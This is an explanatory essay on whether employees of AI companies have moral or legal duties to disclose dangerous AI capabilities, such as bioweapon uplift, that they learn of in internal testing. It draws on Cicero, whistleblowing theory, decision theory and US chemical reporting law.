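# Duties to disclose knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities inside organisations

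## What do people inside an AI company know that outsiders do not?

A duty to disclose a dangerous AI capability is a moral or legal obligation to tell someone else that an AI system can do something hazardous. The issue arises because a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems, test them in private and largely decide when outsiders learn the results. An employee who runs such a test may know for weeks or months that a system can guide an amateur through a step in making a biological weapon, while nobody in government or public health knows. Whether the employee or the company owes anyone a warning depends a good deal on exactly what they know and how long they would otherwise be the only ones who know it.

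An insider here means anyone with non-public knowledge of a company's systems, whether an employee, a contractor, or a tester from another organisation given access by the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

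### Dangerous capabilities and the tests that find them

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to serious harm. The usual example is giving expert help with a biological weapon, and another is carrying out a cyberattack without a human operator. A system may have such a capability and never contribute to any harm, because its developer has trained it to refuse or because nobody with bad intentions gets access to it.

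Developers look for such abilities with capability evaluations, which test what a system can do under set conditions. Testers choose a hazard, decide in advance what result would worry them, and give the system tasks that stand in for the hazard, such as exam questions on virology or a mock computer network to break into. They often test a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the system can do. The most expensive design is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the system's help, others attempt it without, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

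Test results can be hard to interpret, even for the people who produced them. Answering questions about virology is very different from working in a laboratory. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quoted an independent analyst who had gone through OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of the o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

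Testers also tend to find only what they look for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this point about the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay on how well its models predict text. Strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity had appeared once the models passed a certain level on that measure, though it had not been obvious beforehand that they would appear at that level. He expects more such abilities at the next level. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he added that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

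An AI company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Engineers use the new model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This internal deployment matters for disclosure because outsiders normally can't try a model themselves until it is released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe debates at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Because the sources are unnamed, it is hard to judge how widely staff share the fear in its title. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The same article supports this by reporting that unreleased models were behind the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

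### Existence, strength and method

Suppose testers find that a new model can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. They now know that the capability exists. They may also know how strong it is, which could range from saving a trained virologist an afternoon to getting a novice past the step where novices normally fail. And they may know how the company produced the capability, or which prompts, tools and workarounds someone would need to misuse it.

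Insiders may know that a dangerous capability exists, how strong it is, or the method behind it, and they often know only one of these. An insider can tell someone that the capability exists in one sentence, but showing how strong it is takes test results and some account of how the testers got them. A competitor or an attacker would most want the method, but a health ministry could probably do a fair amount to prepare without it. Someone in sales may have heard that the new model is alarmingly good at biology without knowing how good. An engineer may know the training process in detail and never have seen the biology results.

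Disclosure means telling someone who does not yet have the information. The closest recipient is usually a manager or the company's own safety team. More distant recipients are, in order, the board, an outside evaluator under contract, a regulator or another part of government, and journalists and the public. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger outside the ordinary chain of command, or against the organisation's wishes, is whistleblowing.

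Different recipients can use different kinds of information. An article in Transformer argued that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and government officials must be told immediately. To act on the warning, they would need to know how strong the capability is, and perhaps some of the method. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks that the public hear about capabilities closer to when companies notice them, so that people have longer to prepare. He seems to be asking mostly for the public to be told that a capability exists.

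### How far ahead are insiders?

*How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the insiders' advantage in months. The estimate is the judgement of Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He compares working at a frontier AI company, with the private information that normally comes with the job, to being shown everything he would know a given number of months from now. If he cared only about learning things that help AI go well, he would value the two equally at 2.5 months.

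That figure is one researcher's median guess, not a measurement. He says it is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, and he would like someone to run a proper survey. He reached it by considering each area of what employees learn. He thinks the most valuable part is knowledge of safety work: how companies train current models to behave, what goes wrong, and how they fix it. For example, he thinks the public knows very little about how the leading companies implement character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. A commenter on the post thought this field was already fairly open. He ranks early news of what new models can do second, and technical secrets about algorithms and architecture last, since models that anyone can download are not far behind the private ones.

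In Shlegeris's examples, the delay before outsiders learn about a new model varies a lot. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and longest stage of building it, about seven months before release. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. By contrast, Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos one month after it began using the model internally, although it was withholding the model from general release at the time. Shlegeris takes this as a sign that competition now forces companies to reveal their capabilities sooner. Three cases from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and he says he is not very sure of his conclusion.

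Shlegeris also expects the trend to reverse, so that companies may be most secretive when information matters most. A company whose own models speed up its research might get far ahead of its rivals, and would then be under less pressure to release anything. Its best models would stay inside, and outsiders might stop hearing the gossip they rely on. Progress would also be faster, so being two months behind could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant, and the public might get a say only after the important decisions had become irreversible. Regulation or pressure from employees could push companies to be more open.

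Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a signatory of the 2024 Right to Warn letter from AI company staff, had earlier guessed at something slightly different, the typical gap between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), his paper arguing mainly against secrecy, puts this gap at roughly three to nine months but lists no cases in support. Shlegeris's examples fit the guess loosely, with GPT-4 inside the range, o1 a little above it and Mythos well below it.

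The two figures measure different things, so they do not really conflict. Kokotajlo estimates how long a single capability stays unannounced, while Shlegeris estimates the average value of a range of information, much of it dull or already half public. That average can be small even if one item is both alarming and unknown to outsiders. Kokotajlo's figure, though rough, is more relevant to someone who has just watched a model pass a test for weapons knowledge.

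Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months measures the gap between an employee and a very well-connected outsider. He hears rumours and talks all the time to company researchers who want him well informed. A legislator or a hospital planner is much further behind, and nobody seems to have estimated by how much. Companies also divide knowledge between teams, so employees do not know everything. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge covers somewhat more than half of the gap between a researcher like him and the chief executive. The 2.5-month figure does not include the rest of that gap.

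Kokotajlo's range has different weaknesses. It relies on announcement dates, but rumours can reach some outsiders long before an announcement. It also treats everyone in the company as equally informed, although he predicts that only leadership, security staff and a few teams in an internal silo will know what the most advanced systems can do. Finally, it covers only capabilities. Shlegeris ranks knowing how well a company guards a model, or how its managers react to a bad test result, above early news of capabilities, and the company may never announce either.

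One commenter on the Redwood post argued that insiders' lead is much longer, because people inside a company may work on an idea for years before the company knows it will work. Another thought that employment could make people worse informed about some topics, because staff who believe they hold the secret to a capability may ignore outside research on it. Shlegeris also gives examples of the limits of insiders' knowledge, such as the public response to ChatGPT, which seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it.

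### Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026

AI companies watch for models that can speed up AI research itself, because a developer whose models help to build better models could advance faster than its own safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

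Part of the evidence came from models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and dates the end of their training to July, August–September and September–October respectively. The oldest had therefore existed for more than three months when METR published. That delay was already within Kokotajlo's range and still growing, because the model had not been released.

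Including the unreleased models changed the estimated speedup only a little. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace, and METR's benchmark estimate with those models was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the internal models mattered because they made it very hard to maintain that Mythos had been a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, a reading the public models alone had allowed. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. This is some evidence that even well-placed outsiders can miss a speedup this large, and it casts some doubt on Shlegeris's remark in May that he knew enough to make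 reasonable decisions.

The public had known since August that the capability existed, but did not have an accurate idea of its strength. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes the discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report from that month. The public version put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. This small difference matters more if a safety threshold is nearby. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

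Anthropic did not make public the details of what was speeding up its AI R&D. It had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that saying exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster.

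Access did not make staff certain, either. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with the most capable internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be unaided. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic risk report inadequately supported, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. An employee in that position knows that something has changed and roughly in which direction, but it may be that nobody at the company knows how large the change is.

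## When does knowing of a danger create a duty to tell?

The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero took up a version of this question in 44 BC, in the third book of *De Officiis* (On Duties). He imagines an honest merchant who brings a large cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food prices there are extremely high. On the voyage the merchant saw other grain ships heading for Rhodes, and the Rhodians don't know they are coming. Cicero asks whether the merchant should tell them, or say nothing and sell at the highest price he can get.

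Cicero gives the argument to two Stoic philosophers. Antipater holds that the buyer should know everything the seller knows. People are born into a society in which each person's interest is tied to everyone else's, so the merchant should not hide from hungry people that relief is near. Diogenes of Babylon, Antipater's teacher, answers that keeping silent is different from concealing. A seller must declare the defects the law requires him to declare and must not deceive anyone, but he owes buyers no other information. Diogenes adds that he isn't telling Antipater the nature of the gods either, though knowing it would be worth more to him than knowing the price of wheat. When Antipater appeals again to human fellowship, Diogenes asks whether this fellowship abolishes private property, in which case nobody should sell anything.

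Cicero's second case is closer to the sale of a dangerous product. An owner sells a house that he alone knows to be unhealthy, full of vermin and likely to collapse. Antipater compares his silence to refusing to show a lost traveller the way, and thinks it worse, because the seller knowingly leads the buyer into a mistake. Diogenes replies that nobody forced the buyer to buy, and that an auctioneer would look absurd announcing an unhealthy house for sale.

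Cicero decides against both sellers, although he accepts Diogenes's point that silence alone is not concealment. He defines concealment as trying, for one's own profit, to keep others from learning something it is in their interest to know. In support, he cites a Roman case in which priests had ordered a man named Claudius to pull down part of his house, and Claudius sold it without mentioning the order. The judge made him pay for the buyer's loss. In another lawsuit, a man sold a house back to its previous owner without declaring a legal burden on it, and his advocate argued that he had no need to declare what the buyer already knew. Cicero does not give the outcome, but the argument seems sound, because a duty to tell requires someone who doesn't already know.

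This definition fits an AI company that hides a dangerous test result to release a profitable model. It fits the company's employees less well, since they may gain little from the secret beyond keeping their jobs. Cicero's sellers also owe the truth to their buyers, whereas most victims of a biological weapon would not be the AI company's customers. Antipater's appeal to human society would extend the duty to these victims, but the judgment against Claudius would not. In English and American law, bystanders generally have no duty to warn.

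### A duty to prevent harm

Modern writers on the subject mostly discuss employees, and most think that going outside the organisation needs a justification. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, reports a broad consensus that whistleblowing is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it which other reasons can outweigh. The argument he finds most often is that a person who leaks state secrets takes a decision that belongs to elected officials. That argument applies poorly to an AI company, because the public never elected its managers. Loyalty to the employer may still count against telling, but the business ethicist Ronald Duska held that employees have no duty of loyalty, because employment is an exchange of labour for money.

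Richard De George, another business ethicist, worked out the best-known conditions while writing about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes his framework as the standard one in business ethics. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his original wording, which comes to this:

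1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employees have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.
4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
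5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

Under De George's conditions, an employee who meets the first three may go public, and one who meets all five must. He requires more for a duty because going public can ruin a career, and he did not think people were morally required to ruin theirs for a warning that nobody will believe or that will change nothing. Martin and Schinzinger, in an engineering ethics textbook quoted in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, instead hold that whenever their own conditions make whistleblowing permissible, they also make it obligatory.

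Suppose an evaluator at an AI company finds that a new model gives expert help with growing a dangerous pathogen. She tells her managers, but they plan to release the model anyway because they believe its training to refuse such requests will work. On De George's view, she should now take the matter to the board, and she may go public if the board does nothing. It is more doubtful that she must go public. Her records could convince a biologist that the capability exists, but they are less likely to show that release is the wrong decision, since that depends on how well the safeguards work, which another team probably tested. She also has little idea whether publicity would stop the release.

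The account has much in its favour, because it bases the duty on the people who might get hurt and gives the company a chance to fix the problem first. But working through every channel up to the board could easily take longer than the weeks left before a release.

### A duty not to take part

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that this standard theory does not match what we know about actual whistleblowers. The theory treats disclosure as a way to prevent harm without excessive sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer severely for disclosing, often reveal wrongs that would not injure anybody, and rarely prevent much harm.

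Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the Challenger space shuttle. Boisjoly opposed the 1986 launch, in which seven astronauts died, and later testified to the presidential commission. His testimony came too late to save the astronauts, though it stopped his employer from giving the commission a false record. Davis thinks that calling a false record a "harm" leaves the word with almost no meaning of its own.

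Davis therefore bases the duty on complicity, which means having a part in someone else's wrong. He requires employees to disclose what they know from their own voluntary work for a legitimate organisation if they believe that it is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true, but the disclosure doesn't have to succeed. What employees would lose by speaking also matters less to Davis than to De George, since we generally expect people to give up more to avoid doing wrong themselves than to stop others from doing it.

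The evaluator's tests are part of the process that gets the model released. If the company cites her work in a published summary that calls the model safe, she has helped to mislead the people who rely on that summary. Under Davis's theory, she would then have a duty to speak even if she expected nobody to listen.

It is less clear that the managers are doing something seriously wrong. They may have misjudged how well the safeguards work, and an honest mistake is not obviously the kind of wrong Davis has in mind. In some cases, the theory also makes the duty depend on the wrong thing. A salesperson who overhears the test result has contributed nothing to the release and so seems to have no duty under the theory, although a warning from sales might save just as many lives. If the evaluator could end her part by withdrawing her work and resigning, she would no longer be complicit, but the public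 would still not know about the danger.

Defenders of the standard theory have replied that Davis's paradoxes come from misreading the theory and cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. Even if they are right, complicity explains, as De George's conditions do not, why the person who ran the tests seems to have a stronger duty to tell than a colleague who only heard about them.

### A duty that comes with the job

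De George and Davis both describe one person deciding whether to break with an employer. The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think this is only half of the subject. Their *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) distinguishes an "Extrema Ratio" (last resort) view, in which disclosure is an extraordinary act of individual conscience, from a "Deontic" (duty-based) view. In the duty-based view, disclosure is an ordinary practice through which members of an organisation answer to each other for their actions and the organisation can correct itself.

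In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing can be praiseworthy but is not a duty when understood as individual dissent, and that it becomes a duty when understood as part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, they connect this duty to an ethics of office, meaning the responsibilities that people take on with a role. One of these is to look for failures in their own institution and help put them right.

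An evaluator's role is to find out what a model can do and report it to others. Her duty to report would therefore start when the result comes in, before anyone has planned a release, and she would not need to show that lives are at risk. The company would also have a duty to keep a reporting channel open and respond to reports. She would need much less heroism than under the other accounts, and if the arrangement worked, she might never have to consider going to the press.

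The theory mainly concerns public institutions, whose officials hold power under a public mandate, and a private company has no such mandate. The best reply is probably that the leading AI companies have published commitments to test for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. An evaluator hired to carry out such a commitment holds something quite like an office. A harder case arises when the managers listen carefully, give their reasons and release the model anyway. By then the evaluator has done what her role requires inside the company. If going to the press would count as individual dissent, it seems she would deserve praise for it but have no duty to do it.

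*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* raises two objections to a related theory by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti. The first is that whistleblowing should remain a last resort rather than become a routine way of holding people accountable. The second is that the theory doesn't distinguish well enough between degrees of involvement, since people lower in a hierarchy have less power to stop what is going on. The second objection seems right, and the theory could accommodate it. For example, a head of safety who can delay a release owes more than a contractor who ran one batch of tests.

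Under all three accounts, the evaluator should report her result inside the company. The accounts differ on what she must do if the managers say no, and for De George and Davis that depends partly on how sure she is.

### How sure must she be?

Suppose the evaluator says nothing, the safeguards hold, and nobody is harmed. Philosophers disagree about whether she had a duty to speak. Some think duties depend on the facts, in which case she had none, because there was no danger to avert. Others think duties depend on the evidence a person has, in which case she may well have failed in her duty and was lucky that nobody was harmed.

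Frank Jackson gave the standard argument that what people ought to do depends on their evidence rather than on the facts in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If her duty depended on the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, and prescribing drug A would certainly be wrong. Yet any sensible doctor would prescribe drug A. Michael Zimmerman used the same kind of case in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) to argue that people ought to do what has the best prospects given the evidence available to them.

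The evaluator may be in a similar position. If the danger is real, her best option might be to raise a public alarm that stops the release at once; if the safeguards work, it might be to say nothing. A confidential report to government biosecurity officials is second best in both cases, because it is slower than an alarm if the danger is real and wastes some time if nothing is wrong. But it is probably what she should do when she cannot tell which case she is in.

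Defenders of the facts view can answer that their view explains why the doctor would look the drugs up if she had time. She wants to know what she really ought to do, and the evidence is only a means of finding out. That is a fair point about inquiry, but it gives little help to someone who must decide before the release date, so the evidence view is more useful for her purposes.

Davis's theory includes both standards, because the evaluator's beliefs must be justified and true. If she raised a well-founded alarm but the company had done nothing wrong, she had no duty to raise it, although she had good reason to think she did. *Whistle-blowing and morality* discusses this difficulty as a case of moral luck, in which chance affects how we judge what someone did. De George's fourth condition concerns only evidence, but sets a very high standard for it.

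### A five per cent chance

Suppose the evaluator puts the chance that the danger is real and that nobody else is dealing with it at 5%. If it is real, she thinks there is a 10% chance that speaking out would avert it. Fifty lives are at stake. Multiplying these gives the number of lives she can expect to save:

0.05 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.25

On average, this is as good as a one-in-four chance of saving one person. She has to weigh that against what she could lose, including her job, her savings and her chance of working in the field again.

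In a hypothetical case, 400 evaluators in exactly this position all speak out. For 380 of them, there is no unaddressed danger. The other 20 are right, and two of them prevent the harm, saving 100 lives between them. If all 400 lose their jobs, four jobs are lost for each life saved. Many people would consider this worthwhile for society, but it doesn't follow that each evaluator has a duty to make the sacrifice. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) entry on the ethics of whistleblowing asks whether the personal risk makes whistleblowing supererogatory, meaning good but more than duty requires.

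The calculation also depends on whom she tells. If a confidential report to officials had a 5% chance of averting the harm, it would save 0.125 expected lives and might require very little sacrifice from her, so it seems she would have a duty to do that much. Going public would save another 0.125 expected lives, but it would account for nearly all of the personal sacrifice.

De George's conditions would give her no duty to go public here. With a 5% chance of danger, she cannot convince an impartial observer that the danger is real, and with a 10% chance of success, she lacks strong evidence that speaking out would prevent it. It seems wrong that the number of lives at stake makes no difference. If 50 million lives were at stake instead of 50, speaking out would save 250,000 lives in expectation, but she would still fail the fourth and fifth conditions.

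The demand for documented evidence is harder to meet for an AI model than for a car. Ford's engineers could crash a Pinto and see whether the tank leaked. An AI company cannot safely test whether a stranger could use its model to make a weapon, and the safer tasks it tests instead can show that the model has an ability without showing that anyone will get hurt. There are also no earlier accidents to count. The most convincing records may be dangerous to show to anyone if they include the instructions the model gave for making a weapon.

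A defender of De George could reply that the fourth condition requires evidence that the employees' view is correct, and their view could be that there is a 5% chance of disaster. Good test records might convince an impartial observer of that, and also that releasing the model at such odds is wrong. This reading preserves much of De George's position, but it fits poorly with The Ethics Centre's version of the conditions. That version requires documented evidence of a "serious and likely danger", and a 5% chance of disaster is serious but not likely.

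The fifth condition is easier to adapt. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, De George put it more flexibly, requiring that the chance of success be worth the risk the employee takes. A 10% chance could meet that requirement if enough lives were at stake.

The defender can also point out that the last two conditions concern only a duty to go public. Someone who doesn't meet them may still go public if the first three hold, and must in any case have raised the matter inside the company first. Davis reads the standard theory as giving sufficient but not necessary conditions for justified whistleblowing, which would leave room for duties it doesn't mention. That reading is hard to accept for the duty to go public, because De George, as quoted by Lee, says the two further conditions "have to be fulfilled".

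The strongest reply is that if everyone with a 5% worry went public, there would be 19 false alarms for every true one, and people would stop listening. Companies would probably also tell their staff less. The arithmetic is also easy to abuse. The evaluator has some basis for her 5% but may have almost none for the number of lives, and she could justify any disclosure by choosing a large enough number. Asking for documents is a way to guard against inflated estimates.

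A reasonable amendment would still require evidence, but not proof that disaster is likely. The evaluator should be able to support her 5% estimate with test results that a competent outsider could check. How much evidence she needs should depend on whom she tells. She should need more for a newspaper than for a colleague, because a mistaken story can damage a company and frighten many people, rather than just waste an afternoon.

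### Choosing not to find out

According to Cicero, Roman law made sellers of land liable for defects they knew about. An owner who never inspected the foundations therefore had no defects in them to disclose. An AI company can put itself in the same position by not testing whether its models help with biological weapons. If only knowledge creates a duty to disclose, a company that tests takes on a burden that a rival can avoid by not testing, and managers who expect bad results have a reason not to order the test.

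Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is the classic discussion of people who are to blame for not knowing. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know that the treatment was dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant of the danger when he later treats the baby. She asks whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal, and shows that blaming him for the injury is harder to defend than it seems, because he was doing his best with what he knew at the time.

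On either of the two answers, the blame starts with the failure to look, so for an AI company it matters less which is right. Smith describes several ways to bring about ignorance, all of which have counterparts in AI development. A company can investigate too little, by skipping the biology tests. It can make later discovery harder, for example by telling staff not to write up worrying results. Or its managers can have the results and fail to draw the obvious conclusion.

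Zimmerman's version of the evidence view removes part of the temptation to stay ignorant. He ties duty to the evidence available to people, which can include evidence they never looked at. A manager then gains nothing by leaving a report unopened. But this does not help when nobody has run the test, because there is no evidence available. A duty to disclose therefore needs a duty to look for dangers alongside it, or it will reward the companies that look least.

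The duty to look must have limits, since a company could go on testing forever. It seems sensible to expect more testing where the possible harm is greater and the test is cheaper, and to expect it before internal use as well as before release. Nobody is to blame for missing an ability that no one had reason to suspect, but that excuse gets weaker once a company expects surprises. After Pachocki's prediction, for example, OpenAI could not say it had never considered the possibility.

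Most of this duty falls on the company, because an individual evaluator usually can't order a test or pay for one. Her share is to ask for the tests that her role gives her reason to think necessary, and to read the results. How the company tests also matters, because if it runs its biology tests only on the version of the model that has learned to refuse, it is testing the version least likely to show a dangerous capability.

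## Does knowledge bind only when it adds to existing reasons?

Cicero reports a Roman lawsuit in which the seller's advocate argued that his client did not need to declare what the buyer already knew. This suggests a more general rule, called here the additive view, that learning of a danger creates a duty to tell only when it adds to the reasons already present. No well-known philosopher seems to defend this view. But people often think this way when they assume that the government must already know or that somebody else will speak up, and several American safety statutes contain a version of it.

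The view can mean different things, depending on what the knowledge has to add. In the new-reason version, the evaluator with the worrying pathogen result has a duty to tell only if the result gives her a reason to tell that she didn't have before, or tips the balance of her reasons towards telling. In the changed-decision version, she has a duty only if her report changes what the recipient has reason to do, so she need not tell a regulator who will delay the release anyway. In the nobody-else version, she has no duty if someone else has told the regulator or is going to.

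These versions can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a colleague has already told the regulator, who did not believe him. Under the nobody-else version, the evaluator has no duty to disclose, because someone already has. Under the changed-decision version, she may still have one, because the regulator might act after hearing it from two people.

### Is knowledge itself a reason?

On the day before the test, the model could already help someone grow a pathogen, and people would have been safer if health officials had known this. Both facts seem to count in favour of warning the officials, even though nobody at the company was aware of them. It is natural to say that a reason to warn existed but nobody had it yet. On this view, the test gave the evaluator access to an existing reason.

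Philosophers call this access possessing a reason. Errol Lord (2013) argues that it requires being in a position to know the relevant fact. A manager with the test report unopened on his desk meets that condition. In a later book chapter, *What it is to Possess a Reason*, Lord argues that people must also be able to use the fact as the reason it is. A new web designer might see the model's virology score on a shared screen without knowing that most virologists score lower. On this view, he doesn't possess the reason to warn anyone, even though he knows the score.

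In *How and Why Knowledge is First*, Clayton Littlejohn connects reasons more closely to knowledge. He holds that people come to have reasons as a result of knowing something. On that view, the manager doesn't seem to have the reason until he opens the report.

Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, rejects the assumption that having a reason means possessing one that already exists. False beliefs show why someone might reject it. Suppose a software bug produced the evaluator's alarming score, and the model lacks the capability the score indicated. She still seems to have had a reason to warn someone, but the capability can't have been that reason, since it doesn't exist. One answer is that her reason was the score, which was real and known to her. In that case the test created the reason, since there was no score before she ran it.

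The additive view is consistent with either answer, but only if the reasons that count are those a person possesses. If reasons also counted when the person didn't possess them, and the capability was already a reason before the person learned of it, nobody would acquire a duty by finding out about a danger.

Jonathan Dancy's work on how reasons combine is a more serious challenge. Dancy distinguishes considerations that favour an act from enablers, which let another feature of the act count without themselves counting for or against it, as he explains in the 3:AM interview *ethics without principles*. If someone promised to do something, the promise favours doing it, and the fact that nobody forced the promise out of them is an enabler. Knowledge of a danger looks a lot like an enabler. The danger favours telling, while the evaluator's knowledge makes telling possible and lets the danger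 bear on what she should do. If this is right, her knowledge can create a duty without adding any weight of its own, and it is a mistake to look for added weight in her knowledge, as the new-reason version does.

Dancy also describes intensifiers, which strengthen a reason without being one. In his example, someone is in trouble, and the only other person around has a stronger reason to help because nobody else is there. The nobody-else version treats being alone as an enabler, so that nobody has a duty unless the others are silent. Dancy's example suggests the weaker view that when ten people could warn the regulator, each has less reason to do it than a lone insider would, but still has some.

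Another idea is that new knowledge creates a duty only if it tips the balance of reasons towards reporting. Suppose the evaluator's results from last month already gave her enough reason to report, but she put it off. This month's result does not tip the balance, so it creates no new duty. But the additive view does not release her from the duty she already had.

A manager could also abuse the test by judging each result separately. He could dismiss the first worrying result as too weak to matter and the next as nothing new, and so never reach the point where he has to act. A sensible version of the view would require him to consider everything he knows together each time he gets a new result.

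### What a report changes

To examine the changed-decision version, suppose a regulator will delay a model's release if the probability that it is dangerous is at least 20%. That threshold makes sense if a delay does a fifth as much harm as it would prevent when the model is dangerous. The evaluator is four times as likely to produce the report if the model is dangerous as if it is not.

To update on the report, the regulator converts the probability into odds and multiplies by four. A 10% belief is odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, or about 31%. That is over the threshold, so the regulator delays the release. A 60% belief is odds of 3 to 2, which become 12 to 2, or about 86%. The regulator was going to delay anyway, so the report doesn't change the decision. Under the changed-decision version, the evaluator has a duty in the first case but not the second, although she knows the same thing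 in both.

A second report multiplies the odds by four again if it is independent of the first, for example because another team ran different tests.

| Regulator's belief beforehand | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 60% | 86% | 96% |

For a regulator who starts at 10%, the first report is enough to delay the release, but the second can keep that delay in place after the company responds, as it probably will. If the company produces evidence about its safeguards that is four times as likely if there is no danger, this cancels one report. With only one report, the regulator would return to 10% and allow the release, but with two, the regulator would drop to 31% and maintain the delay.

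The report to a regulator at 60% may also matter more than it seems, because regulators make more than one decision. If this regulator would also order the company to stop using the model internally at 80%, the evaluator's report would trigger that order.

All this assumes that the reports are independent. If the second report comes from a colleague who read the same spreadsheet, it adds almost no evidence about the model. It may still help a little by showing that the first person did not invent the spreadsheet.

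In practice, the evaluator usually can't tell what the regulator believes. The official she writes to may start at 2%, 10% or 60%, and her report alone changes the decision about whether to delay only at 10%. If she had a duty only when she knew her report would make the difference, she would almost never have one. The changed-decision version is more plausible, but much less able to excuse silence, if it requires only a realistic chance of changing a decision that matters and includes decisions nobody has thought of yet.

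### The exception in American chemical law

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The Act makes an exception for redundant reports, but only if the person has "actual knowledge" that the head of the EPA "has been adequately informed" already.

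Under the statute, a company needs less certainty to be required to report a hazard than to be excused from reporting it. According to the agency's guidance in the Federal Register (2003), a company should not wait for conclusive evidence before reporting. EPA's *Reporting Requirements* adds that preliminary results and draft reports may be enough. But thinking that the agency probably knows already does not excuse a company from reporting. Even someone 95% sure that a competitor had reported the same hazard would have to report it, because being 95% sure that the agency knows does not count as knowledge.

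A company also cannot excuse its silence by saying that the report would change nothing, because the exception depends on whether EPA has the information, not on what the company predicts EPA would do with it. So the statute does not contain the changed-decision version of the additive view, and it contains only a narrow form of the nobody-else version. A person may stay silent only if they know that somebody else has already reported, not if they merely expect that somebody will.

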